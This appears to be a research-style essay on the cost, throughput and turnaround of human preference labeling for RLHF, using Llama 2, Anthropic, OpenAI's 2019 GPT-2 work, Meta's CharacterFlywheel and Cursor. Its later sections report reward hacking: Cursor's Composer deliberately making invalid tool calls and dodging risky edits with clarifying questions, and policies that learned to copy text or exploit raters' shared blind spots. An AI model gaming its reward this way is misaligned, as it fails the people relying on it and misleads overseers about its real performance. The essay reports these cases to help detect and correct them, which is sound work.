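Experts are worth the extra money only if their labels are sufficiently better than crowdworkers' labels. The best-known evidence is from 2022, when Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The sample was about 320 pairs, so the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

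Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with similar projects such as InstructGPT. They also suspected that their sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on these pairs than on the full test set. The researchers were experts in AI, but not necessarily in the topics of the conversations.

A low agreement rate doesn't tell us who was wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer, the researchers find it with probability $p$, the crowdworkers find it with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

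$$\text{agreement} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Researchers and crowdworkers could agree 63% of the time whether or not the researchers were more accurate. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time. But if both groups were equally accurate, each was right about 75% of the time, and an expert label was worth no more than a crowd label.

Crowdworkers disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with experts. In the Mechanical Turk data, Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choice with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called the pair equal. The tasks and scoring were different, so the near match with Anthropic's 63% is a coincidence. Still, the result suggests that much of the disagreement between experts and crowdworkers would have occurred between any two people.

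Random disagreement is cheap to fix, and training a reward model corrects some of it. Anthropic's largest reward model was trained on crowdworkers' comparisons, but it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The difference is too small to prove much on 320 pairs, but it is what we would expect if the crowdworkers' errors were partly random, because random errors tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons.

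Careful selection can also improve crowd labels without paying professional rates. Bai and colleagues found that about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of their data. They assessed how well those people wrote and how varied their conversations were, and kept working with the ones who did well. They chose this test because it was easy to apply, and guessed that good writers would also judge well, but did not check this by screening people on agreement. Their impression from spot checks was that Mechanical Turk's general and international workers produced considerably worse data than the qualified US workers they otherwise used.

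The TikTok study has a cleaner comparison between an expert and a crowd. One specialist judged 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowdworkers were unanimous. The specialist also agreed with individual crowdworkers more than they agreed with each other (average Cohen's kappa of 0.65 versus 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So the crowdworkers seem to have made roughly the same judgement as the specialist, with more noise. But this was only one specialist applying a written definition to very short texts, whereas choosing the better of two medical answers requires knowledge that a definition can't supply.

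If noise is the only difference, buying more crowd judgements is better value than buying expertise. When each rater is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If each rater is right 75% of the time, the majority of three raters is right 84% of the time, and the majority of five is right about 90% of the time. On the 15-minute task, five crowd judgements cost $35 per usable label and one expert judgement costs $47. The expert would have to be right more than 90% of the time to be worth the higher price.

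The calculation doesn't hold when raters make the same mistake. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work, and asking three of them instead of one wouldn't have helped. Extra votes can even reduce accuracy. If 60% of raters believe a persuasive false claim, a single rater is right 40% of the time, but a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

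Mistakes that raters share are a particular problem for relabeling. Training pushes the policy towards whatever raters tend to choose, including outputs that fool most of them. Random errors don't push it in a consistent direction, but if raters share a weakness for confident-looking references, the policy can learn to exploit it. As training goes on, the outputs that need judging may therefore contain more of the flaws that ordinary raters miss.

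Labelers who aren't experts can catch some of those flaws. They can test a link if they are told to and given the time, and at $15 an hour an extra minute of checking adds 25 cents in pay. Catching a wrong drug dose or an invented legal precedent is more likely to require an expert.

A developer can also reserve experts for disputed pairs. On the 15-minute task, three crowd raters could judge every pair, and one expert could judge only those on which they disagree. If they disagree on a third of the pairs, a usable label costs about $37, roughly a quarter of the all-expert price. The TikTok results give this some support, since the specialist rarely disagreed with a unanimous crowd. But when all three raters make the same mistake, the expert never sees the pair. Having one expert also check a random 5% of the undisputed pairs would add about $1.60 to the price of each label. This would not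 correct most of the shared mistakes, but it would show how common they are.

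## How many comparisons can be collected in a week

A developer with enough money still needs enough people with enough hours. The number of usable labels they produce in a week is

$$\text{throughput} = \frac{\text{raters} \times \text{productive hours per week}}{\text{hours per judgement} \times \text{judgements per item}} \times \text{share kept}$$

Suppose 100 raters each spend 30 hours a week judging, not counting training, breaks or waiting for tasks. Three of them judge every pair, and the developer keeps 80% of the pairs. At one minute per judgement, they produce 48,000 usable labels a week. They produce 3,200 at 15 minutes per judgement and about 700 at 68 minutes, the time experts spent comparing plans and code for testing agents. A relabeling round of 10,000 usable labels would take all 100 raters about a day at one minute per judgement and a little over three weeks at 15 minutes.

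Most of these terms leave little room for improvement. Keeping every pair instead of 80% raises output by a quarter. Collecting one judgement per pair rather than three triples output but makes the labels noisier. Few people can judge for much more than 30 hours a week, and pushing them to go faster risks careless work. Large increases therefore have to come mainly from hiring more people.

### Llama 2's fourteen weekly batches

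The fullest public record of weekly volume is from 2023, for Meta's Llama 2. Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of raters for each batch, assuming each comparison took three minutes and each rater worked 30 productive hours a week.

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per conversation | Tokens per example | Tokens per response | People needed (estimate) |
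|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 | 10 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 4.0 | 555 | 171 | 30 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 3.9 | 603 | 196 | 50 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 3.9 | 653 | 183 | 60 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 604 | 163 | 80 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 4.1 | 655 | 198 | 100 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 3.9 | 662 | 210 | 140 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 3.6 | 670 | 212 | 160 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 3.6 | 675 | 215 | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 724 | 230 | 230 |
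| 11 | 136,868 | 3.8 | 812 | 251 | 230 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 3.9 | 817 | 251 | 300 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 4.2 | 906 | 256 | 350 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 | 420 |
| Total | 1,418,091 | 3.9 | 799 | 234 | |

Weekly output rose 45-fold. *Llama 2* attributes this to Meta taking on more annotators over time and to the annotators working more efficiently as they got used to the task. It does not say how much each contributed, but hiring must account for most of the increase, since even if annotators had tripled their speed, Meta would have needed fifteen times as many of them.

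Meta may also have shifted effort to comparisons from writing example answers, which it had been paying people to do until it had 27,540. In a check of 180 examples, the model's own answers were often as good as the handwritten ones, which suggested to Meta that it could put more of its annotation effort into comparisons.

The workforce estimate depends on the time per comparison. The last batch would have needed about 140 people at one minute each, about 420 at three minutes, and about 690 at five minutes. One minute is almost certainly too short, because reading the two responses would take about a minute and a half at 250 words a minute. Together they averaged about 390 words in that batch, assuming three-quarters of a word per token. The raters also wrote the prompts, which for safety comparisons had to be designed to provoke a bad answer, and Meta collected a safety label for each response.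 Three to five minutes seems more likely, which means several hundred people could handle the largest weekly volume on public record.

They managed this even though the conversations were getting longer. An example in the table is the conversation so far plus one response, and its average length grew from 547 tokens to 1,008. Meta attributes this to deliberately collecting more conversations with several turns. That fits the later batches, where the average rose from 3.6 turns to 4.3, but it cannot explain the whole increase, because the first batch averaged 4.4. The responses also became 63% longer. With more comparisons and longer responses, the final batch contained about 73 times as much new text to judge as the first.

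Meta's labeling operation took time to build up. Its first four batches totaled about 89,000 comparisons, little more than a third of what it collected in the last week. A developer without an established workforce can't expect to get 250,000 comparisons within a week.

The counts in the table also overstate the number of usable labels. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. This was 18% of the first batch but only 0.4% of the last. The later batches contained more near-ties.

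### Anthropic's smaller collection

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues gathered 22,000 helpfulness comparisons over about five weeks, or about 4,400 a week, while updating their policies roughly weekly. Meta's last batch was 57 times that weekly figure. The gap in usable labels is somewhat smaller, because Meta's count includes near-ties and Anthropic's doesn't.

At three minutes each, 4,400 comparisons take 220 hours, or about seven people working 30 hours a week. The project probably had more people than that, each working fewer hours. At an earlier stage, about 20 workers had supplied roughly 80% of the data. If 20 people also did 80% of the work in the later phase, each made about 176 comparisons a week, which takes less than nine hours. Even this small group could therefore probably have produced more than 4,400 a week.

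How raters were paid may also have affected their output. Anthropic recruited them on Mechanical Turk and on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on platforms like Upwork, where they could pay by the hour instead of by the task. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

Skywork's team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, a scale similar to that of Anthropic's team. Publicly reported rates range from a few thousand comparisons a week to about 250,000, mostly because the number of people and the hours they worked differed.

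### Vendor headcounts and the hours behind them

AI companies now closely guard what they ask of their experts, because a rival that found out could copy the training method (Perrigo, 2025, *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*). Outsiders therefore have to estimate today's capacity from what vendors disclose about their workers and revenue.

Reported headcounts at large vendors range from hundreds of thousands to millions. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), in which Mercor's chief executive announced a $750 million investment, puts the company's network at "more than five million experts". Surge AI has hired a million people, according to *The army of fact-checkers marking AI’s homework* (Fortson, 2025). Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, as reported in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language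 feature for which the reporter interviewed more than 30 workers.

These totals don't measure weekly capacity, because they include people who currently have no work. The Chinese feature also gives a more useful figure from Mercor, which says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. That is less than 1% of the network Foody describes.

Even 30,000 overstates the capacity, since most of these people seem to work only a few hours a week. In late 2025, according to *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*, the company was paying its contractors just over $1.5 million a day, or about $50 for each of the 30,000. *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* gives the average rate as $95 an hour, so $50 pays for about 32 minutes of work a day, or about 3.7 hours over a seven-day week.

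Newer figures allow a second estimate. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays reporting by The Information on a Mercor financial document. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and needs to pay about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. (Keeping one-third amounts to a 50% markup on pay, as in the worked cases on price.) The contractors' share is about $15.7 million a week, enough for roughly 166,000 hours at $95 an hour. That equals about 5,500 people working 30 hours a week, or 5.5 hours a week for each of the 30,000 contractors. If the average rate has fallen to $50, the total would be about 315,000 hours a week.

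Mercor probably pays for at least ten times the labor that went into Llama 2's largest weekly batch, which took around 12,500 hours at three minutes per comparison. If Mercor's contractors did nothing but comparisons, with three judgements per pair and 80% kept, 166,000 hours would yield about 2.7 million usable labels a week at one minute per judgement. At 15 minutes they would yield about 177,000, and at 68 minutes about 39,000, which is still almost four relabeling rounds of 10,000.

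The data on Surge are too rough for more than a sanity check. *Feeding the machine* (2025), a feature in The Verge, reports that Surge took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and paid around $30 an hour. If workers received two-thirds of $1 billion, the same share as at Mercor, they worked about 430,000 hours a week, or 26 minutes each across a million people. The headcount and the revenue are from different years, but no plausible correction would make all million people regular workers.

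### Idle workers and scarce specialists

Adding raters would not raise throughput on a project where the existing raters already run out of tasks. Katya, a writer in 科技迷M's feature, joined a Mercor project that already had several hundred people working on it. The project stopped two days later, and a supervisor then announced that it had been canceled. On her next project, managers would announce that new tasks were coming in half an hour. When the tasks arrived, everyone rushed to do as many as possible before they ran out, then asked the supervisors for more.

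Specialists are harder to find. According to *Feeding the machine*, Scale needed 1,200 software engineers in early 2024 and asked Mercor to find them, even though Scale already had hundreds of thousands of people on its books. Garrett Lord, the chief executive of Handshake, a careers site that also supplies experts to AI companies, said in late 2025 that demand was greater than the company could meet. That claim makes Handshake look good, so Scale's request to another company is better evidence of a shortage.

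A relabeling round of 10,000 usable labels takes 9,375 hours at 15 minutes per judgement, again assuming three judgements per pair and 80% kept. That is less than 6% of Mercor's estimated weekly hours. But if the outputs are about heart disease, only the hours of people who can judge cardiology count. If each of them works 5.5 hours a week, finishing the round within a week would take about 1,700 people. Vendors' totals do not show how many of their workers can judge cardiology.

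Managers can also try to get more work from the same workforce. A retail expert in 科技迷M's feature had to write requests that a model would fail at. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, which in theory more than doubles throughput. She began asking chatbots to help write the requests, so part of the extra output was not human work. The vendors forbid this because they are selling human expertise. To look faster, another worker turned off the tracking software while reading the instructions. The recorded hours were therefore too low, which would make raters appear more productive than they were.

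A developer can lose access to a vendor's workers for reasons unrelated to labeling. Perrigo notes that when Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, OpenAI and Google reportedly began winding down their work with Scale because rivals worried that Meta could learn what data they were buying. Handshake says demand for its services tripled overnight. That September, Scale's interim chief executive said the company was still working with both OpenAI and Google. In 2026, Meta suspended its own work with Mercor after a security breach and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子.

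Large developers protect themselves by using several vendors. However, Meta found that model performance differed markedly depending on which vendor and platform the written answers came from, and it advised checking the data from each.

### What laboratories spend on human data

Lord, who sells human data, told Perrigo in a June 2025 interview that the leading AI companies each spend around $1 billion a year on it. He is well placed to know but also has a reason to make the market sound large. Six months later, *Feeding the machine* put the total for 2025 at more than $10 billion, based on rough estimates from investors and industry insiders, and attributed the vast majority to about five companies, which would be close to $2 billion each.

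Vendors' revenues fit the lower figure better. Scale reportedly expected $2 billion in 2025, and Handshake's AI business was running at about $150 million a year that November. Surge made more than $1 billion in 2024. Mercor made less in all of 2025 than the $614 million it made in the first half of 2026. Together these come to less than $4 billion. Smaller vendors, the laboratories' own staff and growth at Surge may account for the rest of the $10 billion, or that estimate may be too high.

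Spending has kept rising. Mercor's annualized revenue was $2 billion in June 2026, and the company told investors to expect $2.8 billion by the end of the year. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, put Handshake's annualized gross AI revenue at nearly $1 billion. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and win Chinese model developers as clients, according to Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. But revenue also rises when the work gets more expensive, so these figures don't show that vendors can deliver proportionally more comparisons.

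A laboratory with a budget of $1 billion a year has about $19 million a week. If it spent all of that on labels at the prices in the worked cases, it could buy 13.6 million crowd labels or 137,000 expert labels a week. Collecting 10,000 expert labels every week would cost about $73 million a year, or 7% of the budget. The laboratory could therefore afford regular relabeling, even by experts, unless it needed this in dozens of fields at once.

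Individual teams have less to spend. Some laboratories let teams or even single researchers make their own deals with vendors, according to The Information, and the smaller contracts range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions. One million dollars buys about 700,000 crowd labels but only about 7,000 expert labels, too few for one round.

### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that human data has become the largest marginal cost of training a leading model. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of major labeling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total reported computing cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The labeling total was about 3.1 times the computing total.

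The two totals cover different things, which pushes the ratio up. The labeling total includes everything the vendors sold to anyone, such as Scale's applications and government work. The computing total covers only the final training run of each model on the list, and leaves out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centers. Human data may still cost more than a final training run, but the comparison does not show that laboratories spend more on people than on computing overall.

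Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the growth in labeling costs largely to Mercor, which started from almost nothing, and do not expect it to continue. The 88-fold figure is also hard to believe for the whole industry. Surge and Scale alone took in about $1.9 billion in 2024, according to the later reports, so growth at that rate would mean they took in about $21 million in 2023. Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 alone may have cost $8 million that year, on Lambert's estimate.

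Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume a price of $100 per sample, which is their estimate of what a person would charge to label one, not what either project paid. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 training samples and $500,000 of computing. At $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 samples and $360 of computing, so its data would have cost 167 times as much. Zhu and Kang point out that the data would still cost more than the computing at a tenth of the price. At $1.41 per sample, the price in the worked crowd case, MiniMax-M1's data would have cost about $197,000, less than half as much as its computing.

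Most importantly for relabeling, the estimate covers every kind of human data, and comparisons are only one of them.

### How much of the work is still comparisons

Vendors and laboratories don't seem to publish how much of their spending goes to comparisons. Available descriptions suggest that the most expensive work is no longer comparisons. Fortune (2025) reports that Mercor hires consultants, lawyers, bankers and doctors to write tests for AI models and *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria for grading outputs. Perrigo reports that the most lucrative data comes from people with PhDs who write down each step they take to solve a problem.

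科技迷M's interviews show how varied the jobs have become. Some workers write rubrics, and others grade those rubrics, apply them to a chatbot's answers, or write an ideal answer that satisfies them. To simulate a workplace, some teams spend days producing a hundred or more files for an invented company, such as a mining firm considering a move into data centers, and a second team uses the files to create tasks that a model fails at. But Katya's second project was closer to the older kind of work. She assessed chatbots' tone and how well they followed instructions in conversations with real users.

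Vendors are also building *training environments*, simulated software in which a model can practice a task and have its result checked. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune. According to Foody, Deeptune had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. In his funding announcement, Foody discusses evaluations, environments and post-training (the stage that includes RLHF) but does not mention comparisons.

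*Feeding the machine* calls data about which responses people prefer a crude signal, but reports that laboratories still buy such older kinds of data along with the new ones. Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, says that demand for the older kinds is "always increasing" and that the different kinds complement each other. Surge grew by selling ratings of chatbot answers, so it would benefit from that demand.

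The reported size of rubric orders gives some idea of where the hours go. People in the data industry told *Feeding the machine* that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for each training run. Workers said that it was not unusual to spend ten hours or more refining one. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, about 14 times as long as all of Llama 2's comparisons at three minutes each. At $95 an hour plus a 50% markup, they would cost about $143 million, which is expensive but possible on a budget of $1 billion or more. (If ten hours is a long time for a rubric and not a typical one, both figures are too high.)

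One ten-hour rubric takes as much labor as 200 three-minute comparisons. If a laboratory bought 50 comparisons for every rubric, comparisons would make up 98% of the items it bought but only 20% of the hours it paid for. Comparisons could therefore easily be a small part of the industry's revenue even if laboratories collect more of them than Meta did in 2023.

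## How long labels take to arrive after a new model version

Turnaround is the time from a new policy version to a reward model retrained on labels of that version's outputs. It can be long even when throughput is high. For example, a developer may receive 50,000 comparisons every Monday, all of outputs from a policy it replaced three weeks earlier.

Hiring more raters shortens the judging but none of the other stages. The round of 10,000 usable labels at 15 minutes per judgement kept 100 raters busy for about 22 days. If everything else takes ten days, the wait is 32 days. With 1,000 raters, the judging takes about two days and the wait falls to 12, so ten times as many raters cut the wait by less than two-thirds. At one minute per judgement, 100 raters finish in about a day, and the other work accounts for nearly all of the wait. Hiring more raters can therefore shorten the wait a lot for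 long expert tasks, but barely at all for short chat replies.

### From a new version to a retrained reward model

First, the developer has to make the new version available to raters. If raters only compare finished outputs, the developer can generate them in advance. If they hold conversations with the model, it has to stay online and respond quickly throughout the collection. Lambert mentions the work of keeping models available as one reason some teams treat writing prompts and comparing responses as separate jobs.

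Raters who chat with the model write the prompts themselves, but otherwise the developer has to choose them. Meta used both methods for *CharacterFlywheel*, its project to train the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To choose prompts from real conversations, it removed private and unsafe material, dropped near-duplicates and then adjusted the mix. For example, at least 10% of the prompts had to be opening turns, and no character could supply more than 3%.

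Reusing old prompts would save time, but it can make the trained model less engaging. Meta trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning twice, once on prompts from the latest version's conversations and once on prompts from earlier versions. In a live test, the model trained on the latest prompts got 10.6% more "engagement depth" (how much active users use the product) and 1.6% more "engagement breadth" (roughly, how many people use it at all). Each prompt in this project includes the conversation so far, including the old model's replies, so it probably goes out of date faster than a standalone question would.

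The outputs then wait for raters, who may be on a standing team that starts the same day or may have other bookings. Quality checks follow the judging and also take a minimum amount of time, because a developer can't identify a careless rater until that person has judged enough items that others have judged too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) sent 5% of its items to five raters each and the rest to one. About 21% of a rater's judgements are then on shared items, so it takes 240 judgements to collect 50 shared ones. Those 240 judgements take four hours at one minute each and 60 hours at 15 minutes each, which is two weeks for someone who judges 30 hours a week.

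Delivery schedules add to the delay. If a vendor sends labels once a week, a label finished just after a delivery waits seven days for the next one, and the average label waits three and a half days.

The turnaround ends when the developer has retrained the reward model. Lee and colleagues say that repeatedly training new reward models on the latest policy's outputs is time-consuming even when a language model supplies the labels, so removing the human raters wouldn't remove the whole delay. At this point the policy still has the flaw that prompted the relabeling. The developer must train the policy against the new reward model, then test and release it, before users see any difference.

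### What buying labels from a vendor involves

Lambert gives the most detailed public description of the commercial process. It is one practitioner's account of a period when the field was moving quickly and vendors could not organize enough people to meet demand.

In Lambert's example, a contract of about $500,000 runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. At the prices in the worked cases, that would buy about 59,000 crowd labels or about 600 expert labels a week. The buyer and the vendor use the first weeks for calibration, narrowing down what they want from raters. Lambert expects the buyer to throw away a larger share of these early batches because of quality problems. Ideally, the data visibly improves the model by week four or five, but sometimes it doesn't. A team new to the work may then spend the last weeks collecting comparisons on outputs from models it has little confidence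 in.

A developer starting from nothing should therefore expect to wait at least a month for a useful correction, plus the time it takes to find a vendor, sign a contract and agree on instructions. New customers can wait longer, since vendors favor customers with large budgets and well-known names. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

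A month is too pessimistic for an operation that is already running, because calibration doesn't have to start over with every new policy. But buyers still have to reserve raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and vendors plan their workforce weeks or months in advance. If a new version of the policy is ten days late, the developer can't count on moving the booking by ten days, and may have to use the raters on the old version or lose the booking.

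Weekly deliveries also don't mean that labels take only a week to come back. If labels take three weeks and the developer sends out new outputs every Monday, a batch will arrive every Monday after the first three weeks, but each one will describe the model as it was three weeks earlier. Meta collected 14 weekly batches for *Llama 2*, so we know how often labels arrived, but not how old the judged outputs were by the time they were used in training.

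### A new version about once a month

*CharacterFlywheel* gives dates for a full cycle, including the release. Meta produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and eight after it, or about one a month in both periods. Four batches of comparisons are dated 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024, so they are 25, 31 and 41 days apart.

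In each cycle, Meta released a version, gathered conversations and comparisons, trained new reward models, and used them to pick good responses for the next model to imitate. The next model then went through three kinds of training, ending with reinforcement learning. After automatic tests and reviews, Meta ran a live test in which a random group of users, typically 10%, got the new version and another group kept the old one. Meta measured the results over seven days.

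Those seven days are more than a fifth of the average gap between batches, and adding raters would not shorten them. The test was useful, though, because not every new version was better. Seven of the eight versions after the launch improved on what users already had, but version 12 reduced engagement depth by 2.9%.

Meta could probably have released new versions faster than once a month. These were product releases, and a team may space them out for reasons unrelated to labeling. The release dates also don't show how much of the time between versions was spent on labeling. There was plenty of material to label, since users were producing millions of conversations with each version.

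### Continuous collection and batches

Collecting labels during training can shorten the wait. Ziegler and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2019 with a version of GPT-2, an early language model. While the model was training, raters supplied by Scale AI chose the best of four outputs from its newest version.

The system tied the speed of training to the arrival of labels. If the run starts with $N_0$ labels and will use $N$ in total, then by the time a fraction $f$ of the run is complete it needs

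$$N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - (1-f)^2\right)$$

Most of the labeling came early, because 75% of the additional labels had to arrive by halfway through the run, or training would pause until they did. To avoid pauses, the target was to keep at least 1,000 requests waiting with the raters at all times. The system trained a reward model before the run began and retrained it 19 times during the run, each time from scratch on all the labels so far. With 60,000 labels in total, no more than about 3,000 new ones arrived between retrainings.

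Labels typically arrived about 30 minutes after the model generated a sample, according to *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's own summary of the work.

For summaries, raters preferred a policy trained on labels collected as the model changed to one trained only on labels of the original model's outputs, by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news articles, with 60,000 labels each. (The paper's introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71%.) Collecting labels as the model changed made no difference on two easier tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, where 5,000 labels were enough with either method.

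Even so, Ziegler and colleagues decided against continuous collection for their future work. Collecting labels, training the reward model and training the policy had become one system, so a bug in any part stopped all of it, and it was hard to experiment with one part at a time. They also had trouble with label quality. Scale had to adapt its checks to the short deadline, and by the time it identified a poor rater, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model. Often nobody noticed that quality had dropped until the training run was over.

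Although the labels were only half an hour old, the most visible result was that the policies learned to copy. On news articles, 98% of the sentences in the summaries came straight from the source, and on Reddit posts 71% did. Raters could check for copying very quickly, and they seem to have used that check as a shortcut, even preferring these summaries to ones that people had written. The researchers disagreed with that preference, and say the continuous setup kept them from discovering and correcting the problem in time.

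They recommended working in batches, as Anthropic and Meta later did, and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains. Each batch can then take far longer, which leaves time to check it.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue for continuous updating. They tested one-off collection, rounds of 25,600 comparisons, and a method that adjusts both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. They write that shorter rounds give better results, but that training new models from scratch each time takes too much computing, which small adjustments to the existing models avoid. Their best version, which also picks informative pairs to label, needed less than a tenth as many labels as one-off collection.

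A larger model simulated the raters in these experiments, so there was no wait for people. With real raters, the waits would add up, because each update needs the labels from the one before. Twenty thousand comparisons in groups of 64 make 313 updates. The waiting alone would take six and a half days if each group came back in 30 minutes, as in 2019, and more than ten months if each took a day. Delays matter much less with rounds of 25,600, because 200,000 comparisons take eight rounds and a one-day delay per round adds eight days. A developer could also send out several groups at once and accept labels that are slightly out of date, as Ziegler and colleagues' system did with its 1,000 waiting requests.

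### Loops that use live user behavior

The shortest published cycles don't use raters. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains some of its models on how users react to them. Those reactions are a different kind of evidence from a rater's considered comparison, but the cycles suggest how fast the stages other than labeling can go.

Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can come directly from whether the user accepts. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

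$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. In September 2025 it took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, which is 25 to 33 million in that time. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of the ones it did make.

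Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming jobs, has a longer cycle. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, reported in March 2026 that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Those five hours cover collecting user interactions, turning them into rewards, updating the model, running automatic tests and releasing the result. That is about 150 times as fast as the average gap between Meta's batches. Some of the difference comes from the testing, because Cursor runs its automatic tests within the five hours and Meta waited a week for its users' verdict. (Cursor has since removed the Composer versions of that time from its documentation, as Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records, so the interval may have changed.)

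Composer also found ways to exploit the reward. It edits files and runs commands through tool calls, which are instructions that must follow a specific format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

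The second case was harder to recognize because the behavior looked reasonable. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through its monitoring and changed the reward.

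The five hours don't include the time people spent in both cases finding the problem, understanding it and rewriting the rule. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, because they complain when a model doesn't do its job. But a short cycle also gives a flaw more chances to grow before anyone notices it. If a problem takes three days to diagnose, the model can go through 14 updates in that time.

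The cycle may also get slower. In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects agents working on longer jobs to return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be less frequent, but it will be about a finished piece of work.

### How long a training run takes

Whether these waits are long depends on how long the policy takes to train. Developers seldom publish that figure, but the 2019 experiment allows a rough estimate. If 1,000 requests are always waiting and each comes back after 30 minutes, 2,000 labels arrive per hour. At that rate, a run with 60,000 labels takes about 30 hours. The system asked for more labels early on, so the rate can't have been constant, and the estimate is only roughly one to two days.

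An accident during the same project suggests a similar length. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce the text raters had scored lowest, which was sexually explicit. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. Labels arrived within half an hour, but this made no difference because raters had no way to stop the training. OpenAI suggests they should have had one, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop the assembly line.

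Today's models are far larger than GPT-2 and may work on a single task for hours, but they also train on many more computers, so a current run could be shorter or much longer than 30 hours.

| Process | Source of feedback | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 summaries, 2019 | Paid raters | about 30 minutes | One sample to its label, without retraining |
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | Users | 1.5–2 hours | Releasing a version and collecting data |
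| Cursor Composer, 2026 | Users | about 5 hours | The full cycle, including tests and release |
| Lambert's example contract | Paid raters | 1 week | The gap between deliveries |
| Lambert's example contract | Paid raters | 4–5 weeks | Start of deliveries to a visible improvement |
| *CharacterFlywheel*, 2024 | Paid raters and users | 25–41 days | The gap between batches of comparisons |

If a developer works strictly in batches, training and labeling take turns. With a run of length $R$ and a turnaround of length $T$, the policy is in training for this share of the time:

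$$\frac{R}{R+T}$$

For a 30-hour run and a one-week turnaround, the share of time spent training is 15%. With the 32-day turnaround from the first example, it is 4%. A two-week run would raise these shares to 67% and 30%, so slow labels are a much bigger problem for a developer whose runs are short. The computers can train other models or work on tasks that need no raters in the meantime, but the model stops improving on whatever the raters are judging until the labels arrive.

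Collecting labels in batches also leaves the reward model fixed during the training run, when new flaws appear. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two that Cursor saw while training its model on simulated programming tasks. The model started leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the command line. Cursor's researchers watch for such habits during training and add rewards that discourage them when necessary. This works if someone can describe the flaw precisely enough to write a rule against it. If people can only recognize the flaw by comparing two outputs, correcting it requires the next batch of labels.

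## How quickly a policy outgrows its reward model

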